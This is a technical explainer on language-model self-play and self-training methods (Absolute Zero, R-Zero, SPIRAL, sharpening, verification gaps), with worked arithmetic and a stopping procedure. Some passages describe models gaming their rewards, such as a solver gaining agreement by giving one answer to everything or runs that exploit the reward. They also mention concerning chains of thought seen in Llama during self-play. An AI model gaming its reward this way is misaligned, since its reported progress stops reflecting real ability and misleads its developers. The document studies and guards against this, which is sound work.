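When a program checks an answer, the result doesn't depend on the answer's style or length. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) uses this kind of check to let a model write its own training problems. One model is both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and the program's output for that input, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing.

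| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What Python checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and an input | The output | Whether the output is right |
| Abduction | The program and an output | An input | Whether the program turns that input into the output |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program | Whether it gives the right outputs for the other half |

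For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The proposer can therefore set a problem without knowing its answer. Python rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and a description.

Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each time the proposer wrote a task, its prompt included a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

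#### The proposer's reward

A task that the solver always or never gets right teaches it little. Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each task several times and reward the proposer according to $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\[2pt] 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Share of attempts that succeed | Proposer's reward |
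|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |

The paper describes this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula doesn't peak at a 50% success rate. With eight attempts, a task the solver gets right four times earns 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.875.

Sampling softens this preference for very hard tasks, because the solver usually fails all its attempts on them and the proposer gets nothing. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward is

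$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 26% with eight attempts, and about 6% with 64. A developer who adds attempts to measure difficulty more accurately would therefore also push the proposer towards much harder tasks.

#### Results by model size

The table shows scores on programming and mathematics tests before and after training. The overall gain is the mean of the two.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Overall gain |
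|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Mathematics scores improved far more than code scores, although the model had trained only on code. Zhao and colleagues see this as strong generalisation, and find it encouraging that larger models gained more. The starting scores suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the improvement. Before training, the 14B model did worse at mathematics than the 7B model, probably more because of how the base models responded to the test prompts than because of what they knew.

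The 7B coder's 15-point gain from self-play also shrinks to 2.1 points when the baseline is the ready-made, instruction-tuned version of the general Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 37.0 on the same mathematics tests.

The 7B coder's overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But the earlier model was 2.5 points ahead on mathematics. Llama gained 4.5 points overall from reinforcement learning on curated problems and 3.2 from self-play. Self-written tasks seem able to come close to curated ones for models of this size, which is useful when good problems are scarce.

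Letting a model choose its own training tasks also poses a safety risk. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced concerning chains of thought when trained this way, and they call for work on making such training safer.

### The majority answer as the label

Python can't check the answers to most questions people ask. R-Zero (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses no checker. A Challenger writes questions, a Solver answers each one several times, and R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Both start from the same base model, and the Challenger earns a reward for writing questions at the edge of the Solver's ability.

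*R-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. On the general tests, the project's page reports gains of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 for OctoThinker-3B after three rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method improves underlying ability. But the training loop receives no information about which answers are right, so training more likely made the models give their better answers more often.

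The design also undermines itself, because the Solver's majority answer becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. Suppose each question has two plausible answers and the Solver votes 11 times, with independent errors.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority label is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 92% |
| 55% | 63% |
| 45% | 37% |

A Challenger that looks for questions that split the Solver's vote will find many like those in the last two rows. A 6 to 5 split looks the same whether the six are right or wrong, so the training can't distinguish a useful hard question from one that teaches an error. Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem, because Python computes the correct output for a hard program as reliably as for an easy one.

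The gains also level off quickly. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) repeated R-Zero's training with Qwen3-4B and 8B base models and found that the stream of new questions stagnates early, around the time Huang and colleagues saw the Solver's ability plateau. The paper suggests this may be because nothing in language forces a question writer to vary its questions, whereas the rules of a game keep producing new positions.

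A developer can measure the accuracy of the labels by taking 100 questions from each round and checking their labels against correct answers found by hand or with a stronger model. If accuracy falls from round to round while the Solver's reward holds steady, the Solver is learning to match its own answers even when they are wrong.

### How self-play collapses

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats stability as the central finding of recent work on self-play. It draws on *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which distinguishes between two things a developer controls, the filter (or "gate") on which proposed tasks enter the training data and the reward for solving them. Most earlier attempts to prevent collapse adjusted the reward, but *Survive or Collapse* finds that the gate matters more.

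The study paired a solver that learns from its own majority vote with two kinds of proposer, one with access to correct answers and one without. Surprisingly, training collapsed faster with the proposer that had access. The proposed explanation is that clean, well-formed tasks give the solver the quickest way to reach answers that agree with each other but are wrong. In the extreme case, a solver that replied "0" to every question would have perfect agreement and receive the highest possible reward. Adding a checker to only one half of the loop may therefore make things worse, and the solver's reward needs a checker more than the proposer does.

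The same study varied the strictness of the gate continuously. The training metrics deteriorated first, while accuracy on a separate validation set held steady until much later. The training metrics may therefore be useful for detecting problems before the model's accuracy drops.

Self-play can fail even with a reliable checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a Conjecturer writes problems for a Solver and gets no reward for problems the Solver always or never solves. With CISPO, a common reinforcement-learning objective, the Solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem. Almost every problem then had a success rate of 0 or 1, which left the Conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from. A different objective kept the Solver's answers varied and the loop running. The paper suggests that CISPO could still work with an added bonus for variety or a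 KL penalty towards the base model.

OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), includes several precautions. It keeps only problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always, removes near-duplicates, and mixes 80% new problems with 20% from earlier rounds. The earlier problems give the solver something to train on when the proposer does badly in a round, and may slow the drift towards a narrow set of questions.

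### From games to mathematics

The rules of a game can replace both the checker and the question writer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The winner got a reward of +1 and the loser −1. After 400 training steps, they tested whether the skill carried over to eight benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning that had not appeared in training.

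| Model | Before | SFT on 25,000 expert games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The skill carried over, mostly in models that hadn't yet been trained to answer questions. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already tuned models gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of what the base models learned may have been to reason at length before answering, which any suitable task could teach. Copying a stronger model's games also gave the two Qwen models more than half of the full gain.

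Liu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that the games taught the model reasoning habits that raised its scores. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three such habits in the model's reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with the games having taught the habits, but they don't prove that the habits raised the scores.

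#### Why the opponent has to improve

Training against a fixed opponent worked less well. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that made random moves, which is evidence that not just any reward would have produced the gains. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% after 16 steps to 62.5% after 384, but its gains on reasoning levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent.

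The model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games, so this win rate doesn't measure progress. Matches against a much older version, or against an outside opponent not used in training, would be more informative.

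#### Thinking collapse

Playing both sides brings its own instability, because some positions are better than others. In noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage, so the model can win from that side without playing well. Liu and colleagues correct for this by keeping a running average reward for each role in each game, and subtracting it:

$$A=R-b_{\text{game, role}}$$

If the first player's average is +0.3, a win counts for +0.7 and a loss for −1.3. If the second player's average is −0.3, a win counts for +1.3 and a loss for −0.7.

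Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it just stated a move, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%. Reasoning length is easy to log, and a steep fall is a reason to stop and read what the model is writing.

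### What enters from outside

These methods all have the model learn from its own output, so they differ mainly in what else each round brings in.

| Method | Source of the tasks | What decides the winner | New outside information in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | A fixed dataset | The example answer | None after the first round |
| Self-rewarding | A separate, fixed model | The model itself | New prompts; an outside judge's choice of checkpoint |
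| SPPO | A fixed dataset | PairRM | Human preferences, as PairRM learned them |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | The true output of each program |
| R-Zero | The model | The majority answer | None |
| SPIRAL | The rules of the games | The rules of the games | Who won |

The last column is a rough guide to how long a method can keep improving, but a reliable check doesn't always test a useful skill. Results checked with Python or the rules of poker are always scored correctly, but few users care about these puzzles, so the benefit depends on how well the skill transfers to other tasks. PairRM scores the kind of answer that users do ask for, though some of its scores are wrong in a consistent direction.

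Newer systems try to extend outside information to more kinds of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents using a proposer that writes questions whose answers can be verified by searching. It claims to match or exceed strong supervised baselines without curated questions and answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where judge bias is hardest to avoid.

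A developer choosing between these designs should also check whether training the proposer improves the solver. In the simplest control, the developer freezes the proposer at its starting point, has it write the same number of tasks, and trains the solver on them with the same checker and compute. If the solver does just as well, the proposer's training added nothing, and the developer can drop it, which removes the less stable half of the loop.

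## Deciding when to stop

SPIN gained most in its first round, and R-Zero's majority labels become less reliable as its questions get harder. Anyone who trains a model on its own output should expect the gains to shrink. The practical problem is noticing when further rounds stop helping or start to do harm.

Majority voting is simple enough to show why gains run out. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If we sample five answers, the majority is right whenever at least three are right:

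$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5=0.683$$

A model that learned to reproduce the vote would improve from 60% to 68.3%. On a question it gets right 40% of the time, training on the vote would lower its accuracy to 31.7%. The table shows how accuracy changes on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question if every round reproduces the vote exactly.

| Round | Easier questions | Harder questions | Average accuracy | Questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts |
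|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 50% | 96% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 50% | 92% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy stays the same, but the model loses nearly all its correct answers to the harder questions. With other mixtures, repeated voting moves accuracy towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose the model initially answers 70 of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. Accuracy then rises from 54% towards 70%. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 46% towards 30%. A developer can estimate this limit before training by sampling many answers to each of a few hundred labelled questions and checking how often the most common answer is right.

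*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, as R-Zero does. In a real network, training on one question also changes the answers to others, so results can be better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that voting can replace correct labels when wrong votes are rare and specific to individual questions, because their effects cancel out over many questions. Even then, training on correct labels gave better results. According to the paper, voting will probably fail on common misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until the errors add up.

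### Can a model learn from its own samples?

There is a general argument that it can't. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $M$ for the model and $Y$ for its samples. The samples depend on the world only through the model, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model's samples contain no more information about the world than the model already contains, no matter how many it generates. If its pretraining text never mentioned the date of a village fair, a thousand guesses won't reveal it.

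Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this argument but reply that a model may contain knowledge it can't easily use. For example, a model that can multiply has everything it needs to factor 8,051, but it may have to try many candidates before it finds 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. If the model then trains on the answer, it learns nothing new about the world, but it can now give the factors without searching.

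The inequality also applies only to a closed loop. A person who picks the best of eight samples adds at most three bits of information per question, and a right-or-wrong verdict adds at most one. New examples can add much more. Strictly speaking, running a Python program adds no information about the world, because the output follows from the code, but it still helps a model that couldn't reliably have worked out the output itself.

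### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers that the model itself scores highly. The score can be a vote or the model's own grade. Their theory uses the answer's log-probability as the score, so a perfectly sharpened model always gives the base model's most probable answer, $y^*$.

A model can easily compute the probability of any answer it is given, but finding its most probable answer can be hard. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "B" and always continues the same way. Each answer that begins with A has a probability of 6%, while the single answer that begins with B has a probability of 40%. Picking the most probable token at each step leads to A and misses the most probable answer. Sampling a few complete answers and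 keeping the most probable one will usually find it, and fine-tuning on the result removes the need to sample several answers next time.

Their main result concerns the cost of this search, which depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most probable answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C$ is 100. If it has 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the others, $C$ is 501, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.1% prompts. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to $C$. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum. For some classes of model, reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on $C$.

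The theorem doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer is right, so Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one. Compared with the original model's greedy answers, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative gains at the best checkpoint, on tasks where selection had already looked promising, so a new project should expect smaller gains. When they selected the most probable answer without training on it, drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened when the model was poor at the task, or when its most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

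### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening can help only while the model's score separates right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}=J(f_w)-J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average accuracy of the model's ordinary answers. $J(f_w)$ is their average accuracy after the model reweights them using its own evaluations, for example by discarding those it labels as wrong.

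Suppose a model answers one question many times and is right a fraction $p$ of the time. If it accepts a fraction $a$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

With $p=60\%$, $a=80\%$ and $b=50\%$, this is 70.6%, so the gap is 10.6 points. If $a=b$, the accepted answers are no better than the rest, however strict the model is, and training on them doesn't teach it which answers are right. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gap is negative and training makes the model worse. Gains therefore end when the model no longer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

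A developer should compute the gap for each question separately and then average the results. If the developer pools all the answers, a model that mostly accepts answers to easy questions will appear to have a gap even when its verdicts on any one question are random.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of many sizes. Their main finding is that, with suitable verification methods, the relative gap (the share of the remaining error that selection removes) grows with pretraining compute. The smallest models had almost no gap on mathematics. On trivia, the gap was below one point at every size, as the information argument suggests, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models benefited meaningfully. Selection raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy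 by 17.0 points from a base of 8.8%.

Repeating the training on GSM8K reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than their gap could explain, because the models also learned the required answer format.

A small gap can also come from the verification method. When a model gave one-word verdicts, the gap was exhausted after one round, but it lasted longer when the model reasoned first. For Qwen2-72B, three methods each had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. It is worth trying another kind of verdict before stopping, since this takes less compute than a round of training.

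The same measurement works when a different model is the judge. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank as the student became more capable, because a better student's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap was not always positive with a small judge, so a developer who keeps the same judge for every round should check that it stays positive as the student improves.

### How the gap closes

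Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the decline as an exponential curve. They measure the solver's uncertainty $S$ as the average negative log-probability of the model's answers, and the verifier's uncertainty $V$ in the same way for the answers it selects. The difference $G=S-V$ drives both of them down:

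$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b)$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ come from a straight-line approximation, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ because the solver improves faster. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$G(t)=G_\infty+(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

Suppose the solver's uncertainty $S$ starts at 1.0 and the verifier's uncertainty $V$ starts at 0.6, with $\alpha$ twice $\beta$ and a final gap of zero. Then $S$ falls by 0.8 and $V$ by 0.4, so both end at 0.2. A larger initial gap leaves more room for improvement.

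The exponential curve fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten epochs well. But most smooth declines look roughly exponential, and a model can also become more certain of wrong answers, so the fit is better evidence of when training will level off than of how accurate the model will be. The same approach can still give a useful rough estimate of how much accuracy is left to gain. If accuracy goes from 50% to 56% and then 59%, the second gain is half the first. If the gains keep halving, all further rounds together would add about 3 points.

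Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with ones from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On average, this added 1.2 and 3.4 points to the final MATH scores of two students, but changed their GSM8K scores by only +0.1 and −0.8. Adding the outside answers early or late made little difference. They help if they are clearly better than those the student can select for itself. On GSM8K, self-training alone had already brought both students to nearly 89%, and DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 91%.

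#### When the reward keeps rising

Several studies from 2026 describe a collapse rather than the plateau that the exponential model predicts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on a model's confidence with rewards based on agreement between its answers. Performance rose and then fell with both. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and engineering choices did not prevent the fall. The researchers propose using the step at which a model collapses as a quick indicator of how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

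Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that runs with up to 128 problems were stable, while runs with 512 or more consistently exploited the reward. The paper attributes this to updates from different problems sharing a direction, so that more problems push the model further along it. Removing the shared component prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

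This is compatible with the idea that errors cancel out over many questions, because a larger dataset averages out mistakes peculiar to one question but reinforces a tendency common to all of them. It is difficult to predict which effect will be stronger. The forecasts in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* ranked runs by risk but were correct no more often than predicting a collapse every time would have been.

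A milder drawback of more self-generated data is diminishing returns, which *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found beyond a moderate number of preference pairs, as repetition and wrong verdicts began to dominate. The paper recommends stricter filtering and more varied prompts.

The verifier, rather than the student, may also cause a plateau. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier to give the student feedback and reports a 30% improvement beyond the level where ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. A checker still supplied the reward, so this isn't evidence that a closed loop can do the same.

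### New abilities or more frequent ones?

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a benchmark. After training, it has a 60% chance on half of the problems and never solves the others.

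| | pass@1 | pass@6 | pass@7 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 47% | 52% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is three times as good with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found such crossovers in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many, and the set of problems they could solve shrank as training continued. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' successful solutions. Distillation from another model, by contrast, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

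The best-known reply is ProRL, which trained for much longer on a varied set of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. According to Strozzi, the trained model had higher pass@k across the whole range of k and solved problems that the base model had not solved at any number of attempts tried. It also solved graph-colouring problems larger than any in its training.

A base model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, and even 300 straight failures would only suggest a success rate below about 1%. Strozzi found that apparent zeros on one set of tasks came from taking too few samples.

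That study is among the cleanest recent tests because no stronger model took part. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote small programs to transform text, an interpreter checked them, and the model trained on the ones that worked. In all four runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the base model when each had eight attempts, but fewer when each had 64. The gains also slowed from round to round. In one run, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points in one round and 2.3 in the next, although the gain on harder tasks grew from 3.2 points to 3.9. The study covered only one small model and a few rounds of SFT, so it can't rule out what ProRL reports for thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

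*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. But GSM8K is school mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about problems near the limit of what a model can do.

Theory offers some support to both sides. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of these methods makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a model can learn to solve a hard problem by training on easier ones first. Suppose a solution needs two steps, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If training on easier problems raises its success rate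 on each step to 50%, it will solve the hard problem 25% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training doesn't provide this progression, and that a suitable curriculum can teach a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it.

Whether raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to 25% counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. The evidence suggests that short training runs mostly make a model succeed more often at things it could already do. The case for new abilities is strongest for long training on varied tasks with a reliable checker.

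### Self-improvement reversal

A model's score can rise while it gets worse in other ways. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) calls this self-improvement reversal. Wu, Li and Liu trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and code. In each round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem. They then trained it with SFT on its correct answers, with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or with the two methods in turn.

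Single-attempt accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds before it levelled off or fell, compared with two or three rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments. The gains may have lasted longer because the known answers gave Wu's team a filter that didn't weaken as the model improved.

For Mistral-7B, later versions solved problems that the first version had missed, but the first version solved nearly all of these when it had up to 64 attempts. On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone could produce that result, so the mathematics and code results are more convincing.

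Meanwhile, both right and wrong answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Models trained on GSM8K with SFT, or with alternating SFT and DPO, also got worse at algebra problems from MATH. DPO alone improved the overall algebra score but widened the relative gap between scores on the easiest and hardest levels.

Wu and colleagues read that widening as a sacrifice of harder problems, but their measure doesn't establish this. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the easiest level and from 20% to 24% on the hardest, the relative difference grows from 67% to 70% even though the model has improved on both. Developers should look at the accuracy for each level instead.

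The study also gives a rule for choosing a method. DPO or the alternating method gave the best final score when more than half of the first model's sampled answers were right, and SFT usually did when less than half were. The rule holds in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception is Mistral-7B on MATH.

### When real data prevents collapse

Variety can disappear even without a biased reward. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use an unusual but valid method, and each round trains a new model on 100 answers sampled from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses that method. A model that matched its training set exactly would then never use it again. Under these assumptions, the chance that two random answers differ falls on average by 1% per round, to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

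If 10% of each training set comes from fresh real examples, lost methods can return, and variety settles at about 95% of its original level. Larger training sets also slow the loss of variety. This kind of collapse comes from chance, so a modest share of real data is enough to prevent it.

A filter that favours wrong answers is harder to counteract. Return to the question that the model gets right 40% of the time, with training on a majority vote of five. Suppose a share $m$ of the training answers are correct examples for that question and the rest are majority answers. After one round, the model's accuracy is

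$$(1-m)\times 31.7\%+m$$

This exceeds 40% only if $m$ is above about 12%. With 10% real examples, accuracy keeps falling and settles near 11%. With 20%, it rises to 45% after one round and 53% after two, at which point the vote starts to help. The real data therefore has to cover the questions the model gets wrong, with enough examples to outweigh the model's errors. Examples of what the model already does well may preserve variety but won't correct the vote.

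A reliable checker is an alternative. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on generated data degraded models, and one in which a reliable checker prevented this. In Strozzi's experiment, each round trained the model only on its own verified programs, and neither accuracy nor the variety of correct programs collapsed. But the experiment ran for only a few rounds, and the base model still did better at 64 attempts, so keeping some older or human-written examples in the training data is sensible even with a good checker.

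### A stopping procedure

The developer needs some correct labels that it never uses in training. About 500 questions is a reasonable start. If a round makes 6% of the answers newly right and 3% newly wrong, the net gain is 3 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so 500 questions are just enough to detect it. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

1. Set aside these questions, with a range of difficulty, and a separate set for the final score, as when choosing checkpoints.
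2. Before training, sample 64 answers to each question. Record single-attempt accuracy, majority accuracy, pass@64 and the generation-verification gap.
3. Write down a stopping rule, such as two rounds in a row without a gain larger than the noise, or one round with a clear loss.
4. After every round, repeat the measurements with the same questions and sampling settings. Also log the training reward, answer length, the number of different answers per question and scores on a few unrelated tasks.
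5. Save every checkpoint, and return to the last good one when the rule says stop.

The same 64 samples give pass@k for smaller $k$. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate for one question is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 right answers out of 64, pass@8 is about 24%.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and pass@64 both rise | The model is reaching more problems, or had trouble with the format before | Continue, and check the newly solved problems with more samples from the starting model |
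| Accuracy rises, pass@64 holds steady | Existing abilities are becoming more frequent | Continue while the gain is worth the compute |
| Accuracy rises, pass@64 falls | The model is giving up rare correct answers | Stop if later training or users will rely on many samples; otherwise add varied problems and watch closely |
| Reward or agreement rises, accuracy falls | The model is exploiting the reward or reinforcing its errors | Stop at once and return to an earlier checkpoint |
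| Accuracy is flat, the gap is near zero | The model can't pick out its better answers | Try another verification method, then a checker or new data |
| Accuracy is flat, the gap is still positive | Selection works, but training isn't passing on the benefit | Check the learning rate, the number of steps and the training data |
| Accuracy rises, unrelated or harder tasks get worse | The gain is narrow | Return to an earlier checkpoint or mix in examples of what was lost |
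| Answers become much shorter, or one answer appears for many different questions | Collapse may be starting | Pause and read a sample before running another round |

If there are no correct labels, a developer can still monitor length, variety and repeated answers, but these won't show whether the model is becoming more confident in plausible mistakes. As with overfitting to weak labels, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. A developer without correct labels is therefore safer deciding in advance to run only one or two rounds, and using the savings to have a few hundred answers checked.
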